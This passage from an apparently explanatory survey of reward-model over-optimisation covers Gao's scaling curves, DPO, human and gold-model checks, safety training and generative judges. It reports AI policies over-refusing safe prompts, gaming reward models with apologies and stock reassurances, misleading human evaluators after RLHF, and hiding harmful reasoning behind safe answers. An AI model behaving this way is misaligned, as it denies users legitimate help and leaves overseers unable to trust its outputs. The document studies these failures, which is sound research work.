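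The team also found that, at a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, which a developer could also achieve by stopping the run early. They add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Retraining the reward model on fresh answers should help more. Suppose a developer splits training into $k$ rounds with a new reward model for each, every round covers a distance of $d/k$, and the coefficients stay the same. The formula for reinforcement learning then becomes

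$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

In the invented example, replacing the reward model once, halfway to the old peak, would add 0.75 to a gold reward of 1.08. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, which may be too optimistic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

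### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Their rule is the upper limit from the selection argument, which grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$ for $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$. They also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can reach this limit up to a constant factor, so the slow growth is not just the result of a loose bound.

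To test the rule, they repeated the 2022 experiment with newer and larger models. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They formed 300 pairs per prompt and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of $n$.

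For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The pattern also held for an idealised form of KL-penalised training, which the team calculated by reweighting the sampled answers. It still held, though somewhat less closely, after they added enough noise to change 33.6% of the labels.

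If data is the limiting factor and the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 3{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.6}{8.0}} \approx 1.25$$

So a hundred times as much data would give a quarter more improvement. However, the results support strongly diminishing returns more firmly than any particular percentage. A line in $\log M$ fits the smallest proxy almost equally well, and if improvement were proportional to $\log M$, the gain would be 58%. The fitted lines also have an intercept, which changes the ratio. The complete formula contains $p$, the fraction of answers relevant to a prompt, and with the earlier value of $p = 0.001$, the limit rises by about 80%, from 2.0 to 3.6 standard deviations.

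The experiment also can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the dataset of 3,000 covered 10 prompts and the dataset of 300,000 covered all 1,000. Some of the improvement probably came from the wider range of prompts. If so, a developer who collected another 297,000 comparisons on the same 10 prompts would see less improvement.

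The rule also suggests how far to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$, so a hundred times as much data justifies about 4.6 additional nats. For best-of-n, this means increasing $n$ in proportion to the number of comparisons.

It is less clear whether the gold reward falls or levels off past this point. The theory predicts that it levels off. The reward model in the proof gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data, so the proxy and gold rewards are equal on average and a larger KL budget can't make the policy worse. Real reward models have no such guarantee. Aouad and colleagues plot full best-of-n curves for four dataset sizes, but they analyse only the peaks and don't say whether the curves fall afterwards. Their law therefore describes how much gold reward a developer can gain, while Gao's curves remain the better guide to how much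 can be lost by optimising further.

### Training without a separate reward model

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by not training a reward model at all. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It takes the expression for the reward from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and inserts it into the Bradley-Terry loss:

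$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is again the KL penalty coefficient. The policy thus contains its own implicit reward model, and training needs neither sampling nor reinforcement learning.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

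With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under the weakest constraints, the best policy often appeared after only a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, whereas the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data don't favour either of Gao's formulas.

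Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for answer length, since DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for long answers in its training data. Over-optimisation persisted, so length was not the only feature that the policies exploited. Within each model size, the accuracy of the implicit reward model was not clearly related to the quality of the summaries.

They attribute the decline to a gap in the loss function. Suppose two annotators compare answers A and B to the same prompt and disagree, and nobody compares either answer with C. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also writes them equally often. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes C and writes A and B equally rarely. The comparisons contain no evidence that C is good. In ordinary RLHF, a reward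 model would score C before the policy learned to write it, though that score could be wrong. DPO has no such step, so a gap in the data directly affects the policy.

### Checks with people and known answers

GPT-4 is still a language model, and Gao's gold standard was itself a reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But a larger model can still be a mediocre substitute for people. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the gold model matched the preferences in its validation data 75.2% of the time. Gao's gold model also made mistakes, such as scoring the riddle's correct answer, the sponge, slightly below the pothole.

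Human comparisons provide direct evidence for the basic shape of the curve, and some of that evidence predates Gao's work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an experiment in which people compared reference summaries with summaries from policies trained to different degrees against an early reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

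*AlpacaFarm* (2023) shows that using an artificial judge can also hide over-optimisation. Policies trained on human comparisons got better and then worse, but those trained on comparisons from a simple GPT-4 annotator showed no decline, which could lead a developer to train for too long. The decline reappeared when the researchers made their simulated annotators less consistent, and they suspect that inconsistent human labels lead to worse reward models. Inconsistency can't be the only cause, because Gao's labels were perfectly consistent and the gold reward still fell.

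A recent study used human ratings to examine the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. They gave more weight to the items with high proxy scores, as KL-penalised training would, and calculated how the average human rating changed. In Gao's notation, they prove that the gain for small $d$ is approximately

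$$A d + B d^2, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_J$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy score and the human rating, $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and $B$ describes how the curve bends. This is the same shape as Gao's best-of-n formula, now with a derivation behind it. With a correlation of 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.1, the human rating rises by about 0.22 standard deviations, before the correction for $B$.

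One of their proxies was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward v0.2. When they predicted how human ratings of summaries would change under optimisation against it, including $B$ reduced the error at a KL divergence of 0.1 by 27%. The bend in the curve is therefore measurable very early. However, their main tests stop at 0.1, which even best-of-2 usually exceeds, so the tests can't show where human ratings would peak.

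Choi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on 968 pairs that the same Skywork model labelled. On a separate reward model, the policy gained 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that ideal KL-penalised training would have gained at the same KL divergence. Real training can thus fall short of the theoretical curve well before over-optimisation becomes visible.

Questions with known answers provide another independent check. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than at the start. The answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. GRPO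 software often averages KL divergence over tokens, whereas Gao's figures are for whole answers, so the two may not be comparable. Still, this result is another reason not to treat a small logged KL divergence as proof that a run is safe.

Human evaluators can be fooled as well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged answers from before and after RLHF. In three set-ups, two with question answering and one with programming, 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes on the answers from after the training. In the question-answering set-ups, they used the full three minutes both times, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. If trained policies get better at making wrong answers convincing, human ratings can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse, and a peak measured with human judges may come later than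 the true peak in quality.

### What the averages hide about safety

None of these studies measures safety on its own. Gao's prompts were general instructions, and about a third of Aouad and colleagues' training prompts were about coding. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves on Anthropic's HH dataset, but it mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

A gold model also can't expose errors it shares with the proxy. In the 2022 experiments, both were GPT-3 models, and the proxy learned only from the gold model's labels. If the gold model had scored phishing emails inside novels highly, the proxy would probably have learned to do the same, and the measured gold reward would have risen as the policy wrote more of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models may limit how well the results transfer to real settings.

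Averaging would still be a problem even with a perfect gold standard. Suppose 2% of prompts are harmful requests, and best-of-n follows the invented curve from earlier on the other 98% ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$). On the harmful requests, the reward model is less reliable, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

| KL divergence | Ordinary prompts | Harmful requests | Average over all prompts |
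|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 3.8 | 1.00 | −0.91 | 0.96 |

The average peaks at a KL divergence of about 3.8. Stopping there would give the best policy overall, but its answers to harmful requests would be almost one standard deviation worse than before optimisation. Those answers were best at a KL divergence of 0.25, which best-of-3 sampling already exceeds.

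## What over-optimisation looks like in safety training

Some of Anthropic's early chat assistants recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question, which made them much less useful. The reward model learned from two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful answer, and the other counted as the safe choice.

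Training then put almost no limit on how far the policy could move from its starting point. The KL coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points. On prompts meant to provoke harm, the policy's scores reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples, while its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

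Bai and colleagues think "I can't answer that" probably earned a very good score on harmful requests. To learn this reply, a policy only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. They would have preferred a policy that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. But the crowdworkers' choices steered each conversation towards harm, so after the first turn the data gave little guidance on what a very good reply looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

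Later experiments show at least three ways safety training can go wrong. The table reuses the phishing request and the office manager who wants a sample email for staff training.

| Failure | What the score rewards | What a person would have wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The policy refuses too much | Refusing the office manager | A sample email for the training session |
| The policy learns the surface of a safe answer | Apologies, warnings and comforting phrases | A refusal that really leaves out the phishing email |
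| The policy stays unsafe because the reward gives no direction | Nothing, or the highest-scoring of several phishing emails | A refusal, which the policy never sampled |

### Refusing too much

Plain GRPO increased over-refusal much more in some of the four reasoning models Chen and colleagues trained than in others. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that each model refused.

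| Model | HarmBench, before and after | XSTest, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2 → 32.6 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 → 27.7 | 0.4 → 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0 → 31.9 | 1.2 → 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3 → 18.8 | 0.4 → 25.6 |

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so the last model went from refusing one to refusing 64. The more GRPO reduced harmful responses, the more it increased over-refusal, though four models are too few to establish a rule. The 8B DeepSeek model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks also fell, from 67.7% to 63.3%.

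These figures cannot be confidently attributed to a Skywork-style score, because Chen and colleagues do not state which reward they used for the plain GRPO runs. In a preliminary study, they trained on harmful prompts with a binary reward, safe or unsafe. For their own method, Beacon, they used continuous scores from ArmoRM, the reward model that had labelled most of Skywork's first dataset. If the plain runs used the binary reward on harmful prompts, refusing was always correct, and the reward may have contained no errors.

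A policy can learn to refuse too much even when the reward is correct. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an update on a harmful prompt also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble it. The paper analyses training on given answers, but reinforcement learning changes shared weights in the same way, so the effect probably occurs there too. Simply weakening the updates from harmful prompts could make the model less likely to refuse when it should.

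Beacon counters over-refusal in two ways. On harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score alone. On harmless ones, it also depends on utility and honesty:

$$R = \min\left\{s,\ \frac{s+u+h}{3}\right\}$$

where $s$, $u$ and $h$ are the scores for safety, utility and honesty. Suppose a refusal to the office manager scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, while a helpful answer scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The safety score alone favours the refusal, but the combined reward is 0.6 for the refusal and 0.8 for the helpful answer. Beacon also adds an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only, so the policy has more freedom to change its behaviour on harmful ones.

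On Qwen3-8B, a version of Beacon without either measure refused 14.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. The combined reward alone reduced this to 6.6%, the extra KL penalty alone to 7.8%, and both together to 1.2%. (Some of the other figures in this comparison look wrong. Chen and colleagues give the first version an average safety error of 2.36%, but if this is the same four-benchmark average as in their main results, 14.4% on XSTest would already bring it to at least 3.6%.)

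### Learning the surface of a safe answer

A policy can also produce phrases that usually accompany safe answers without giving a better answer. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) saw this in *Constitutional AI* when they replaced human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgements. They trained the reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the language model, which judged pairs of answers against written principles, and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people.

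Policies that trained too long against this reward model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy clearly rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were valued and worthy. A person would have wanted the rejection, but the reassurance has little to do with the question and may well have been added because it raised the score.

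Overconfident labels probably contributed. When the labelling model reasoned in writing first, it usually gave its choice a probability close to 100%. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, and found that policies trained without this limit gave more extreme responses. This may be because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label trains the reward model towards a score gap of $\log(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$, while a 60% label trains it towards a gap of only 0.41. When the gap is smaller, the policy gains less reward by exaggerating whatever separates the two answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers also seemed to help.

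Preference data often contain features that make this kind of shortcut easy to learn. *UNMASK* (2026) reports simple text patterns that predict which answer is labelled as preferred. In its safety data, 89% of answers with apologetic language were preferred, and their odds of being preferred were 25.5 times those of other answers. Answers with eight or more line breaks tended to be rejected. A network that only counted apologies and line breaks could therefore score fairly well on such data, and at least one reward model has learned to favour apologies. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking groups the exploitation of such features with verbosity and exaggerated politeness.

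Language models that act as safety judges can have the same weakness. Safe answers often include apologies, source citations and offers to help with something else. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests judges with these features and concludes that the judges are not robust to them.

An apology can be appropriate, though. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (OpenAI, 2024) counts a statement of inability to comply as a safe refusal if it comes with an apology. What the paper calls a hard refusal must also contain nothing beyond a brief refusal. Adding advice on how to recognise phishing emails would break that rule, while RMB's labels would favour the advice. The apology becomes a problem when it raises the score of an answer that still contains the phishing email, or of a refusal to the office manager.

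Best-of-n can also favour partial refusals. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, selected answers with either an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model or a much smaller one that uses the language model's internal representations. GPT-4o then sorted the answers to XSTest prompts into full refusals, partial refusals and full compliance. Best-of-n significantly increased the share of partial refusals with either reward model. The paper plots these shares without giving percentages, and its description of the increase doesn't separate safe from unsafe prompts.

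Deng and colleagues report how much selecting the highest-scoring answers reduced the percentage that were unsafe. They sampled eight answers per prompt from a model without safety training.

| Answers kept | Ordinary reward model | Smaller reward model |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Top four | 26.8% | 27.3% |
| Top two | 20.2% | 23.5% |
| Top one | 16.2% | 20.8% |

Choosing the ordinary reward model's favourite of eight answers halved the rate of unsafe answers, from 33.4% to 16.2%. If every answer had an independent 33.4% chance of being unsafe, all eight would be unsafe for only 0.015% of prompts, and a perfect reward model would almost always find a safe one. But some prompts lead to unsafe answers more often than others, and for some the model may have written eight unsafe answers, so the reward model may not be responsible for all of the remaining 16.2%.

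Deng and colleagues do not explain why best-of-n favours partial refusals. The reward model may give separate credit for the wording of a refusal and for relevant detail. Suppose refusal wording is worth 2 points and relevant detail 1.5. A plain refusal scores 2 and the phishing email 1.5, but an answer that warns against phishing and then includes a sample email scores 3.5. If 5% of the policy's answers take this form, best-of-8 returns one 34% of the time and best-of-32 81% of the time. A person would have wanted the scammer to get only the refusal and the office manager only the email.

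Automatic safety checks can also miss empty answers. A Llama model trained with Deng and colleagues' method answered a question about getting a fake ID by claiming that fake IDs don't exist, because governments issue identity cards. Two safety classifiers marked this as safe. The answer is harmless but false, and a reward based only on those labels would give it full credit.

Rewarding a reasoning model only for its final answer leaves its written reasoning unchecked. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* describes cases where the reasoning is harmful but the final answer is safe. Scoring the reasoning too doesn't fully solve the problem, because reasoning that goes along with a harmful request without giving explicit instructions may still receive a reward of around 0.3. The paper's method therefore gives a higher reward the earlier the reasoning identifies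 the harm, and zero if it never does.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach, rewarding a model for exploring harmful reasoning and then returning to a safe answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest over-refusal among a wide range of models, without a loss of safety. Harmful reasoning before a safe answer is therefore not always a failure, but it is a bigger concern if users can read it.

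### Staying unsafe without direction

GRPO gets little training signal about safety from a request that the policy almost never refuses. If each answer has a 2% chance of being safe, only $1 - 0.02^8 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$ of eight-answer groups contain both safe and unsafe answers. With a reward that is simply safe or unsafe, the other 85% provide no such signal, because every answer in the group gets the same reward. A developer would need 35 answers per group for an even chance of including a safe one.

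On difficult harmful prompts, Chen and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe answers stayed high during training while those answers became more varied. They attribute this to an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more answers. When all the answers within reach are unsafe and get the same reward, only this bonus and the KL penalty affect the policy, and the best policy is

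$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

where $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues set both to 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. Suppose the policy writes one of three phishing emails, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Taking square roots and rescaling changes these to about 70%, 22% and 7%. The rarest email becomes seven times as likely, and the policy still never refuses. Without the entropy bonus, $\alpha$ is 1 and the probabilities stay the same.

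This is not over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the proxy reward isn't rising. A different risk with a continuous score is that GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring answer even when all eight sampled answers are unsafe.

In 1,000 groups of eight answers, again with a 2% chance that each answer is safe, about 850 groups contain only unsafe answers. If the scores within each of these groups are evenly spaced, the highest-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1.53, and half of the answers get a positive advantage. GRPO therefore reinforces about 3,400 unsafe answers from these groups, whereas all 1,000 groups contain only about 160 safe ones. If the reward model ranked the unsafe answers at random, their effects would mostly cancel out. But if it consistently scores one kind of phishing email higher, the policy will learn to write that kind.

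The first Skywork reward models could well give the most polished phishing email the highest score. Their safety data had no pairs comparing two compliant answers, so the models have to rank phishing emails using what they learned from other data, most of which favours correct, well-written answers. This is inferred from the training data, not measured. If it is right, the score would rise as the emails became more convincing, which would be over-optimisation in the full sense.

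Beacon guides the policy by also training it to copy a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, so the reward is no longer the only training signal. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, the added training increased the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%. Beacon also drops the quarter of sampled answers that differ least in advantage, so that updates come from answers that differ more clearly.

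On the 8B DeepSeek model, the complete Beacon method brought over-refusal back to 0.4%. Harmful responses fell to 3.1% on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 12.4% after plain GRPO. But on HarmBench, the rate of harmful responses was slightly higher with Beacon (20.9%) than with plain GRPO (18.8%).

### Exploited errors and skewed preferences

The reward model behind the therapy replies may have been partly right about what its annotators preferred, even though the replies look like a clear case of a policy exploiting a reward model's errors. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues explain that the old instructions concerned only harm, which probably produced many comparisons that favoured evasive answers. A reward model that learned this preference predicted the comparisons correctly, but the comparisons didn't express what the developers wanted.

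For the later evaluations, crowdworkers had new instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. They gave the assistant trained on the older human comparisons lower harmlessness ratings in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had become more evasive. Anthropic had also changed its provider of crowdworkers, which may partly explain why the new ratings disagreed with the older comparisons.

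A developer can try to tell the two causes apart by having different judges compare answers from early and late in training. The table shows which answers each judge would prefer if only one cause were present.

| Judge | If the policy exploited errors | If the preferences were skewed |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model used in training | Late answers | Late answers |
| A reward model trained on separate data with the same instructions | Early answers, unless it shares the errors | Late answers |
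| People with the original instructions | Early answers | Late answers |
| People with instructions that match what the developer wants | Early answers | Early answers |

In the first 2022 report, Bai and colleagues had already used a second reward model to check for over-optimisation. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher average scores than the other. Both halves came from the same instructions, so this gap suggests that the policies exploited errors in the reward model they were trained against. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may share some failures, which this test can't reveal. It also can't reveal skewed preferences, since both halves contain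 them. The project probably suffered from both problems.

Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. The instructions weren't the only cause of the disagreement. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, so some of the disagreement was probably noise that averaged out over many comparisons.

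Exploited errors in the reward model and skewed preferences need different fixes. Stopping training earlier or collecting more comparisons can reduce exploited errors. If the preferences are skewed, more comparisons under the same instructions only make the reward model fit the wrong preference more accurately. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking by the gap between the score and what developers want, so their definition covers both.

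The DeepSeek model's refusals of 64 harmless prompts could have either cause, or neither. A developer with access to the training reward could score each refusal against a helpful answer to the same prompt. If the refusals score higher, the reward is at fault, and the developer can then check whether the people who wrote the labelling instructions would agree with that ranking. If the helpful answers score higher, the policy most likely learned to refuse from its training on harmful prompts, and adding more harmless prompts to the training mix should help.

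## How generative reward models differ as a training signal

A discriminative reward model such as Skywork-Reward outputs a number that reinforcement learning can use directly. A generative reward model, or judge, writes text, so a developer first has to turn its judgement into a number for each response. The choice of method can matter more than the judge's size. *RRC* found that a 3-billion-parameter judge whose verdicts were turned into rankings trained a policy about as well as an 8-billion-parameter judge whose token probabilities served as rewards.

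### Turning text into a reward

The simplest conversion uses the probability of a preference token. The judge reads the prompt, a sampled response and a reference response, and has to write "A" or "B" to name the better one. The reward is the probability of the token for the sampled response:

$$r(x,y) = P_{\text{judge}}(\text{A} \mid x,\, y,\, y_{\text{ref}})$$

Wang and colleagues take as the reference the response that the policy writes when it always picks its most likely next token.

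A judge can also write a grade for each response, such as 8 out of 10, which a program then reads from the text, as with DeepSeek-GRM. (The discriminative model in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* is also called GRM but is unrelated.) RM-R1 instead writes a verdict on which of two responses is better. Online DPO can train directly on these verdicts because it only needs to know which of two newly generated responses was preferred. A discriminative model can supply the same kind of label by scoring both responses, and *RightDiff* (2026) uses Skywork-Reward, GPT-4o's grades and a rubric-based judge interchangeably as label sources for DPO.

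For GRPO, Wang and colleagues have the judge compare every pair of responses in the group. Each response's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins.

Suppose the policy has written the four answers to the earlier phishing request, and the reference response is a vaguer version of the email. The table gives plausible rewards, with the resulting GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Answer | Discriminative score | Preference token | Written grade | Wins in the group |
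|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with advice | 3 (+1.26) | 0.99 (+1.00) | 9 (+1.13) | 3 (+1.34) |
| Bare refusal | 2 (+0.63) | 0.99 (+1.00) | 8 (+0.86) | 2 (+0.45) |
| Email | 0 (−0.63) | 0.01 (−1.00) | 1 (−1.00) | 1 (−0.45) |
| Email with tips on spam filters | −1 (−1.26) | 0.01 (−1.00) | 1 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.34) |

All four methods favour the refusals, but with the preference token, GRPO reinforces the bare refusal as much as the one with advice. Probabilities this close to 0 and 1 are typical when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the judge reaches the token. Wang and colleagues trained a judge to label single responses after reasoning, and found that 42.3% of its probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9. If all the responses in a group beat the reference, their rewards might range only from 0.991 to 0.998, and GRPO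 would magnify differences that could well be noise.

Written grades often tie simply because a ten-point scale has only ten values. Having the judge grade each response several times and adding up the grades reduces ties, since the sum of eight grades can take 73 values.

A ranking separates every response but doesn't record how much better one is than another. Eight responses in a consistent order always have win counts from 0 to 7, so eight nearly identical refusals get the same spread of rewards as a group that ranges from excellent to dangerous. Wang and colleagues' argument that win counts reflect the size of the differences between responses is therefore only partly true.

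Verdicts can also contradict each other. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To avoid such cycles, Wang and colleagues collect several votes on each pair, accept the results with the largest vote margins first, and discard any later result that would complete a cycle. Without this step, the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval2, a set of 805 chat prompts, fell by 0.6 points with the 3B judge and by 1.9 points with the 8B judge.

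### How DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 learn to judge

A language model can learn to judge by copying example judgements. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 add reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct verdict (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *RM-OPD*).

RM-R1 first writes a rubric for the request. For the office manager who wants a sample phishing email for staff training, the rubric's criteria might be that the answer provides a realistic sample and points out the warning signs. RM-R1 then judges two responses against the rubric and picks the better one. During training, GRPO samples several such judgements of the same labelled pair and reinforces those whose verdict matches the label.

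DeepSeek-GRM writes a critique and grades the responses. A fixed rule checks whether the grades agree with the known preference, and the result is the model's training reward. When the finished model judges new responses, it can write several independent judgements and combine them by voting. A developer can therefore get a steadier and finer score by using more computing time, without retraining the judge.

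The training reward for both judges is verifiable in the same sense as a mathematics reward, because a program can compare the verdict with a stored label, but the label is still someone's opinion. If the annotators wrongly preferred a response that refused the office manager, reinforcement learning would teach the judge to argue for that refusal.

*CompassJudger-2* (2025) also trains a judge on its verdicts. It samples written judgements, uses those that reach the correct verdict for supervised fine-tuning, and adds a policy-gradient loss on the verdict token. Reinforcement learning can make a large difference, at least in a narrow domain. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare short stories. Before training, it agreed with the reference labels 60.0% of the time. Training it to copy the reasoning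 of a 32-billion-parameter model raised this to 64.7%, while reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

### What the judgements cost

Suppose one training step uses 256 prompts with eight responses each. Skywork-Reward scores each response once, which takes 2,048 passes through the network. A generative judge that compares every pair makes 28 comparisons per prompt, or 7,168 in total. If each comparison is 500 tokens long, the judge generates about 3.6 million tokens per step.

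| Reward | Judgements per prompt | Judgements per step | Tokens written per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 8 | 2,048 | None |
| Preference token without reasoning | 8 | 2,048 | About 2,000 |
| Written grade with reasoning | 8 | 2,048 | 1.0 million |
| Verdict on every pair | 28 | 7,168 | 3.6 million |
| Verdicts against eight anchors | 64 | 16,384 | 8.2 million |
| Verdict on every pair, eight votes each | 224 | 57,344 | 28.7 million |

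The judge also reads two responses for every verdict, so comparing all pairs means reading seven times as many responses as scoring them one by one. Judgements can also be much longer than 500 tokens. One of the judges Su and colleagues trained averaged 4,395 tokens per judgement on their tests. At that length, the 7,168 verdicts would total 31.5 million tokens.

Anchors are fixed responses that a reference policy writes before training. Each new response's reward is the number of anchors it beats. Wang and colleagues present this as requiring less computation, but it needs fewer verdicts than comparing every pair of responses only when the number of anchors is less than half the number of other responses in the group. With eight responses, the limit is three anchors, and their main experiments used eight anchors. Larger groups would see a saving. For 64 responses, eight anchors would need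 512 verdicts, while comparing every pair would need 2,016.

Wang and colleagues report training times that differ less than these counts suggest. With 8B reward models, a run took 8.2 hours with the discriminative model, 10.5 with token probabilities, 13.2 with all pairs and 10.6 with anchors. Eight GPUs ran copies of the judge while policy training continued, so these totals leave out some of the judging time. The anchor runs were faster than the all-pairs runs even though they needed more than twice as many verdicts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to precomputing the anchors, but that doesn't reduce the number of verdicts, so the times are a rough guide at best.

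Some newer designs try to avoid most of the written reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), for example, combines a scalar score with written reasoning in one model to use fewer tokens.

### The same data in two kinds of reward model

Skywork-Reward usually differs from the generative models it is compared with in both type and training data, which makes the effect of type hard to isolate. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training both types from the same Llama models on the same 40,500 comparisons from HelpSteer3. The generative model also learned from the annotators' written explanations, which a discriminative model cannot use directly.

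The generative model was clearly better at ranking responses on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a second test of judges. The team then used each type of reward model to train a Llama-3.1-8B policy with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The policy reasoned in writing before answering in one set of runs and answered directly in the other. The reward models scored only the final answers. The table gives the results with 8B reward models.

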